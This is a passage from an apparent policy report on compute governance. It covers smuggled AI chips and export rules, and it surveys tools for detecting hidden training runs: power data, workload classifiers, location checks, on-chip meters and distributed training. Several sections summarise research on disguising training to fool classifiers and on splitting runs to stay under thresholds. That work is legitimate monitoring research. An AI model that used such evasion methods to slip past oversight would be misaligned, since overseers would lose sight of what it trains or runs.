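An H100 in a working server draws about 1,275 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts. Newer chips do more work with the same power. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 system, from the Blackwell generation, draws about 1,833 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so matching the work of 100,000 H100s takes about 72 megawatts.

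| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Power if all H100s | Power if all GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 7 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 72 megawatts |
| 660,000 | 840 megawatts | 480 megawatts |

These figures cover only the servers. Networking and other equipment add about 14 per cent in Epoch AI's model, and cooling and electrical losses add another 10 to 70 per cent, so 660,000 H100s in one place would need between 1.1 and 1.6 gigawatts. That is more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces, and a grid operator would almost certainly notice it. Ten thousand H100s draw about as much as 10,000 American homes, which is a lot for an office block but ordinary for a factory.

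More efficient chips are making it harder to detect clusters by their power draw. A cluster that could train Grok 4 in 100 days would draw 74 megawatts with H100s but only 42 with GB200s. A power threshold set for one generation of chips can miss much larger projects that use the next, just as a fixed compute threshold misses more as training methods improve.

A power reading can show that a building uses a great deal of electricity, when that use began, and whether the load is steady, but not which chips are inside. One hundred megawatts of computing equipment could be 69,000 H100s, GB200s equivalent to 121,000 H100s, or Trainium2 chips equivalent to 75,000. Heat readings add little, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses leaves the building as heat, so a thermal image mostly measures the same thing less precisely. Thermal images are still useful where an overseer can't read the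 meter or the owner generates power on site. Even an underground data centre has to release its heat somewhere.

Neither reading shows what the chips are doing. Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI chips ran recommendation systems for posts and advertisements and the other half did frontier AI work. Epoch AI is unsure of the split, even though Meta publishes accounts as a listed company. From outside, a cluster training a dangerous model looks much like one running an advertisement recommendation system, and cryptocurrency mining can also produce a large, steady load.

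Power data are more useful for checking a declaration. If an owner says that 50,000 chips are running in a hall and the meter shows enough power for 10,000, something is wrong. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, which would allow this check. The check works only for chips that are supposed to be switched on, because an owner can say that the missing ones are in storage, where they draw no power.

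### Two routes to 660,000

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly what xAI had at the time, and a third of the AI compute in China. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

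Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first, it collected allegations that chips had been diverted from lawful buyers to forbidden ones, using indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025 and leaving out attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

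The estimate then corrects for allegations that are false or exaggerated, chips that never arrived, and smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form,

smuggled total = alleged total × share that is true and arrived ÷ share detected.

If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed ones and all the others reached China, that makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central discount of 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting reduces this to 153,000. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which implies a total of about 610,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The full model, which draws every input at random many times, gives 530,000.

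The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. Dividing 153,000 by 10 per cent yields 1.5 million, and dividing it by 80 per cent yields 190,000. These figures almost match the model's range for this route, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all the uncertainty could come from the detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on its estimated detection rates of about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument by analogy, but chip smuggling could differ from tax evasion in many ways.

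The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is not illegal, so journalists could find and talk to many of them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found a similar number a month later. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which ranges from about 200 to 12,000. It allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Finally, it assumed that about 82 per cent of chips pass through middlemen and raised the total to include the rest. The resulting estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

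The two routes give similar answers, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Both rely on much of the same journalism, and some of the chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI also combined the routes by averaging their random draws, which raises the median and narrows the range. That is why the combined range starts at 290,000 when the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true figure is above 300,000, which seems too strong because its own diversion route gives a 5 per cent chance that the total was below 180,000.

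Two earlier estimates, from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and from ChinaTalk, are lower but well within Epoch AI's range.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

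The three estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried more of the newest models. About half of the smuggled chips in its 2025 estimate are Blackwells, which the *Financial Times* found to be the most sought after and most widely available on the Chinese market. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS one and Epoch AI took much of its model of sellers from CNAS too. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions would therefore affect all three.

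Assuming Epoch AI's mix of chip models, servers holding all the smuggled chips would draw about 670 megawatts in total, but no single site needs to draw nearly that much. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s draw about 0.4 megawatts. Smuggled chips are therefore a problem for satellite monitoring mainly if somebody gathers tens of thousands of them in one place, which a state or a very large company could do. A small group could run about seven copies of Kimi K3 with just 300 chips.

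### The cases behind the estimate

Much of the 282,000 rests on allegations that no court has tested. The largest case involves people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reported that, according to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

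One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the court had set his trial for 2 November. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the servers reportedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. It also reports that Taiwan has indicted nine more people over the smuggling of Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

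Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy but not how many chips reached China. Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of chips got there, because the indictment alleges that the South-East Asian company sent on most of what it ordered. If only the $510 million worth arrived, the simplified calculation above gives about 370,000 smuggled H100-equivalents instead of 610,000.

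The evidence against Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is weaker. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia didn't catalogue. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation on 16 November 2026. They have announced no charges, and Megaspeed says that it complies with all laws.

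Some smaller cases are better established. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100-equivalents, which investigators believe reached China. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the current administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Police recently arrested a California man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

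### How long detection took

According to the indictment, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges. An audit took place in August 2025, and the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the South-East Asian buyer long before the case became public. An inspection didn't settle the matter either. The indictment alleges that in December 2025 Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer about servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China.

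Officials noticed Megaspeed sooner. The company was founded in 2023, and the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after its own monitoring for diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. But the department did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The *New York Times* has since reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, so the delay may have come as much from decisions about how to respond as from a lack of information.

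In another case, a $120 million order was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment installed. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

These delays are long compared with the time needed to train a model. Somebody with a large enough cluster could finish eight 100-day training runs in 29 months. Finding the chips afterwards may help convict a smuggler and deter others, but by then the model would already exist and be easy to copy. To prevent a training run, an overseer would have to find missing chips within weeks.

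However, this record comes from fairly weak tracking. American controls mostly depend on sellers checking their customers, with occasional inspections, and chips don't have to report their location after the sale. Continuous location checks might do much better. On the other hand, the buyers were mostly businesses in a country where the resale trade is legal and sellers advertise openly. A covert project that bought chips once, quietly, and never resold them would leave fewer witnesses. Known cases are also probably biased towards large ones, which attract more attention from investigators and the press.

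Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. This markup matters little to a government but may be prohibitive for a group with modest capital, which could more easily rent chips.

### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimates don't include chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. Until recently, such use looked legal. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the rule didn't expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became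 some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. BIS now says such rentals have needed a licence since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

There is no good public figure for how much computing power Chinese developers rent this way. Counts by owner list it under the data-centre company, and counts by location would list it under Malaysia. China's share in the table of owners therefore understates what Chinese developers can use, even after adding the smuggled chips.

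A rented chip is still much easier to oversee than a smuggled one, because it has a known owner at a known address who can identify the customer and switch the chip off. If the United States makes renting harder, some of the demand may move to smugglers or to Huawei. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when American restrictions on the H20 increased the incentive to smuggle. Stricter rules on renting would reduce the compute that Chinese developers can get, but could also leave outsiders knowing less about the compute those developers still have.

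### The export rules now in force

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export policy this year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security requirements, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). More powerful chips such as the B300 remained off limits. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). However, BIS's guidance (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

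The largest change took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers has 90 days to get one. Services used only for commercial recommendation systems are exempt.

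"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives about 15,800 for an H200 and 60,000 for a B300, so the limit is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. The H200 servers would draw roughly one megawatt and the B300 servers 0.4, far too little to find by satellite. The rule therefore relies on data centres checking who their customers are, and sellers must keep records of how those checks work.

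The limit is low compared with the largest training runs, but it allows enough computing power for followers. At the H100's speed, 760 chips could in about five months supply the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. Someone who stayed just below the limit could train a model like V3, which was close to the frontier at the end of 2024. The limit counts linked data centres together if they share a workload, so a customer can't avoid it simply by splitting a training run between them.

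The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports every transaction monthly, including the chip model, the number of chips and their final destination. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The monthly reports could give the US government a much better count of chips in these countries than any outsider has, although they don't show whether chips are moved later.

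It is too early to know whether the rule works. One early test could be A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best servers. The *New York Times* reported that the centre was expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, which would now probably need a licence.

All of these rules depend on where a customer is based, not on what it intends to do. A militia or cult in a country without an arms embargo could rent 760 or 7,600 chips from an American cloud company without anyone needing an export licence. The company would know it had a large customer, but would have no reason under the export rules to ask what that customer was training.

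## Tests of tools for monitoring training

A cloud company can learn a good deal about what a large customer is doing without reading its code or data, because it already records how many chips the customer uses and for how long for billing. An overseer could start using such records now, and could also send inspectors or reward informants. Other proposed tools, such as a tamper-proof meter inside each chip that adds up its operations, don't exist yet. The tools differ in whose cooperation they need, and researchers have tested few of them against an operator trying to defeat them.

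### Records, customer checks and inspections

Cloud providers' billing systems record the type of chip, the hours of use, the power draw and the network traffic. A training run the size of Grok 4's would appear as about 140 million H100-hours, which a provider would find hard to miss. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and classes these records as ready to use. But a developer that trains on its own chips leaves no such records, and each cloud company sees only what a customer rents from it.

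For 15 months, until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer a reporting system, though nobody found out how well it would work if a developer were dishonest.

Customer identity checks resemble those at banks. The cloud company verifies who owns and runs the customer and asks what the computing is for. Under the American rule of 19 November, data centres must already find out where a large customer's parent company is based. A bill that the House has passed would go further and let the Commerce Department license remote use of chips that could seriously threaten national security, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

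Such checks are better at establishing who a customer is than what it intends. They also require providers to share information, because a customer that one company turns away can try another, perhaps in another country. Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. That would be cheap for large customers, but a group renting 40 chips to run Kimi K3 would probably never come near a threshold meant for frontier training.

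Physical inspections need no new technology either, though the operator or its government has to let the inspectors in. Inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. They also depend partly on what staff tell the inspectors, as the alleged false statements in the Supermicro case illustrate.

Whistleblowing needs only one cooperating insider. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. The bill would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting channel, and a credible report would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The bill covers illegal chip exports but not secret training runs, so an employee who knew only about a forbidden run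 could not claim a reward.

The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on the size of the project. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With n people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 39 per cent for 50 people and 99 per cent for 500. The same formula gave the chance that at least one of many developers acts recklessly, but here having more people helps the overseer. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and members of a cult or staff at a military laboratory may be much less willing to report than employees of a company.

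### Recognising training from outside

An overseer can use workload classification to find out what a cluster is doing. In this method, a program learns to tell training from other work by its physical effects. Training runs a model forward to make predictions, then works backward through the calculations to find how each parameter should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, and a finished model answering users runs only the forward step. Training therefore has a different pattern of power and memory use.

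Tools for detecting AI training work well on clusters whose operators cooperate. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from an MIT supercomputing centre identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari also wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that identifies training runs from readings that chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The readings add almost no running time and reveal no code or data, whereas an earlier approach, which used a detailed profiling tool, added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time. The classifier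 was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. They then tested it on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of its training. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier, but it fell to 43 per cent on the hardest family. The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar hardware. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when they trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, but was often below 50 per cent when they trained it on a consumer chip and tested it on a data-centre chip.

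These results assume that the readings are genuine. This assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the company controls the machines. An operator that owns its machines also controls the software that reports the readings, so an overseer would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

The overseer could instead bring its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier identified the work as training, running a finished model or non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. They tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. For three of them, a classifier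 trained without examples of the disguise being tested detected at least 99 per cent of the training runs. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, and adding a rule based on a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent.

The tests all used a single chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp say the method would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Fitting probes in a cooperative data centre seems feasible, but a covert project would not give anyone the access to fit them.

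### False alarms when violations are rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an overseer checks jobs on clusters whose owners have declared that they do no training. Let p be the share of jobs that are really hidden training, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent jobs that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f).

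The table uses Rahman and Tajdari's rates, with r = 0.989 and f = 0.0306, for 10,000 jobs.

| Hidden training | Violations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 10 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1 job in 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1 job in 1,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1 job in 10,000 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |

If most operators obeyed the rules and only one job in 1,000 were a violation, the overseer would investigate about 30 legitimate jobs for each violation. This problem was barely visible in the experiment because more than 60 per cent of the runs were training. The 95 per cent figure from cooperative clusters isn't enough to work out how many false alarms to expect when violations are rare. If it meant that 5 per cent of legitimate jobs set off an alarm, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real at a rate of one violation per 1,000 jobs.

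A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With one violation in 1,000 jobs, a second test with the same error rates would leave about ten real alarms and nine false ones. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, so an overseer could also wait until many chips had looked suspicious for days. But repeated readings don't help with a lawful program that always resembles training, because the classifier makes the same mistake every time.

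The classifier also can't distinguish violations from legal training, because a chip's power draw doesn't show whether the resulting model is dangerous or whether the developer has a licence. Most training is legal, so in an ordinary data centre the classifier is most useful for checking what the owner has declared.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Location checks answer a narrower question. A server at a known place sends a chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

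distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because network delays can only make it seem farther away than it is. Those delays mean that a slow reply proves little about where the chip is. The evidence also depends on how well the chip protects its key. The method is fairly coarse, so it may be hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on.

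Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip's owner has to run the software and keep the chip connected, unless the chip is designed to stop working without a check.

Nvidia has come closest to a working product. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. China's cybersecurity regulator had already asked whether such features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It shows operators where their chips are but can't switch them off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running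 worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that the service would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to join.

Nvidia has since made using the software less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that it first required cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, although it still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November 2026 it announced that all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install the software. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. But it hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet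 Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

The service covers just over 100,000 chips, while analysts expect Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026. It doesn't cover Huawei's chips. The seller also holds the records, and outsiders may not want to rely on its word. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said recently that the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, which US authorities are still investigating.

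### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques available at enactment.

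The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, such as signal-delay checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't compel companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that some existing security practices would count. Passing the bill therefore wouldn't guarantee that exported chips report their location. If the department chose audits, their effectiveness would depend largely on whether inspectors arrived unannounced, which "periodic" doesn't require.

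In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the checks. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes already exist on H100s. A prototype shows that the checks are feasible, but not how they would perform on millions of chips whose owners have a reason to cheat.

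The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed to join the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass that package, which it has done every year for half a century. The committee's version applies to chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it wouldn't help find a covert project inside the United States.

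### Network taps and meters inside chips

An overseer who knows where a cluster is may still want proof of what it computed. The overseer could use network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, to check whether the cluster ran only the program its owner declared. The owner would have to let someone install the taps, and both sides would have to inspect them, because a faulty or rigged tap could leak the model.

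*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, this approach still needed engineers to design suitable taps or identify existing ones, and researchers to work out how to confirm from intercepted data that a cluster had run only the claimed job. The analysis would also need small clusters that both sides could guard, so that neither could steal data or falsify the result.

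On-chip metering would count a chip's operations directly, as a rule based on FLOP requires. Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors per circuit, 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari thinks each circuit would need more transistors once designers add protection against physical attacks. The second puts a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure beside the chip. This would be easier to protect, but all the chip's data would have to pass through it, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. The third and cheapest reuses the performance counters that H100s already have. Engineers made those for debugging, so they offer the least protection against a hostile owner.

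Metering needs the cooperation of chipmakers, including Chinese ones if the field is multipolar. Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If work began now, wide coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, if training methods keep improving quickly, some capabilities that now need a large cluster might need only a few chips.

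How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle stop companies from tampering with their chips to avoid paperwork or licence costs. A well-resourced non-state group could attack the hardware of some chips, and a state could do so with a specialised laboratory. Even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one, though it might compromise them during manufacture. Ansari therefore argues for chips that show signs of tampering that inspectors can look for, rather than unbreakable chips.

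### Why the tools for a treaty are the least ready

A national regulator can often rely on cloud companies that obey its laws, but a treaty has to work between governments that distrust each other. Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because they have stronger and weaker versions. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
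|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, power monitoring, inspections, workload classification with a cooperative operator | Refusing cloud access, export controls, licences based on reported compute |
| Needs engineering | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks in software, workload classification against a hostile operator | Outside limits on how chips connect |
| Needs research | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, sealed monitoring processors | Off-switches inside chips |
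| Speculative | Approval of each large run by several governments, using digital signatures | Limits on connections built into chips |

Ansari finds that most of the strongest tools for a treaty are in the bottom two rows. The main exception is inspection, which is ready but can't show what a cluster was doing between visits. Ansari based the ratings on published papers, not new tests, and some may already be out of date. Since April, Rahman and Tajdari have produced evidence on hostile operators, and Nvidia has released its monitoring service and begun to require it. Metering has not made comparable progress toward use.

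Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. They start from the need to verify that declared training runs and test results are genuine, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. They then describe six largely independent layers that could each provide evidence of this. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

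The personnel layers are largely ready, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every technical problem they identified, so they think states could eventually have confidence in such a system. A government that signed a treaty today would have to rely mostly on spies, informants and inspectors.

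Besides readiness, another obstacle is that the mechanisms that give an overseer the most control also alarm the people being overseen. A remote off-switch, for example, would give its holder great power over other countries' economies. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses one, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

### Training across many sites

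Most of these tools are designed for large training runs that happen in one place. In an ordinary cluster, the chips exchange results after almost every step over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. If a developer can spread the chips over many sites, each site is smaller and its power draw is harder to notice.

Distributed training gives each site a copy of the model and a share of the data. Each copy trains separately for a while, then the sites combine their changes and start again from the same point. If the copies take 50 steps between exchanges instead of one, the sites communicate 50 times less often. The sites can also compress the changes they send. For a model with 72 billion parameters, sending a two-byte number for every parameter over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three hours. With 146-fold compression, it takes about 80 seconds. Training this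 way is somewhat less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the combined result a little worse.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers and no central body is in charge. Large companies already use distributed training, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. No project had fully achieved decentralised training by mid-2025, but several start-ups with about $145 million in combined funding were trying.

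Public training runs over the internet have grown quickly. The largest had about 10 billion parameters when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run from 2025 with 7.5 billion parameters that split the model across machines, so that no machine had to hold all of it. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) reported a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone could help train over an ordinary connection. The paper compares it with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run that was still in progress. *Agora* (2026) has since described another system for training over the internet, designed for mixed hardware that can join or leave at any time.

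Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, the best-known of the earlier 10-billion-parameter runs. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, and today's frontier models probably take even more. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. By the calculation used earlier for other models, 56 H100s in one room could do the same computation in 100 days. So far, then, every public model trained over the internet is one that a small company could train in an ordinary building.

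### What spread-out training does to oversight

Kryś and colleagues expect training runs to get harder to detect. If a developer splits a run across several cloud companies, each company sees only part of it, and the run may never cross a threshold that applies to each company separately. The companies would have to share information to see the whole run, which raises questions of privacy and competition.

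Stopping a training run could also become harder if it is spread across a network without a central coordinator. A government can order the operator of a single data centre to switch it off, but such a network has no obvious person to order, and it can keep running when some of its machines fail. This matters more for a system that is already misbehaving than for a planned training run, because there may be little time to find everyone involved.

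Low-communication training doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, however. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain relevant and the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt the same methods. They also see benefits, such as letting people contribute private data without handing it to a company and reducing the concentration of power. An overseer can join a run that is open to anyone, which makes open projects like Covenant-72B much easier to monitor than covert ones.

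The larger worry is a developer who hides chips across many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled this case and found that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites too small for any proposed monitoring rule to cover. The model extrapolates well beyond the experiments it is based on and assumes the developer never runs short of good data. Rahman thinks the general finding is robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain.

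Rahman also rated possible countermeasures. These are the four that the paper recommends.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
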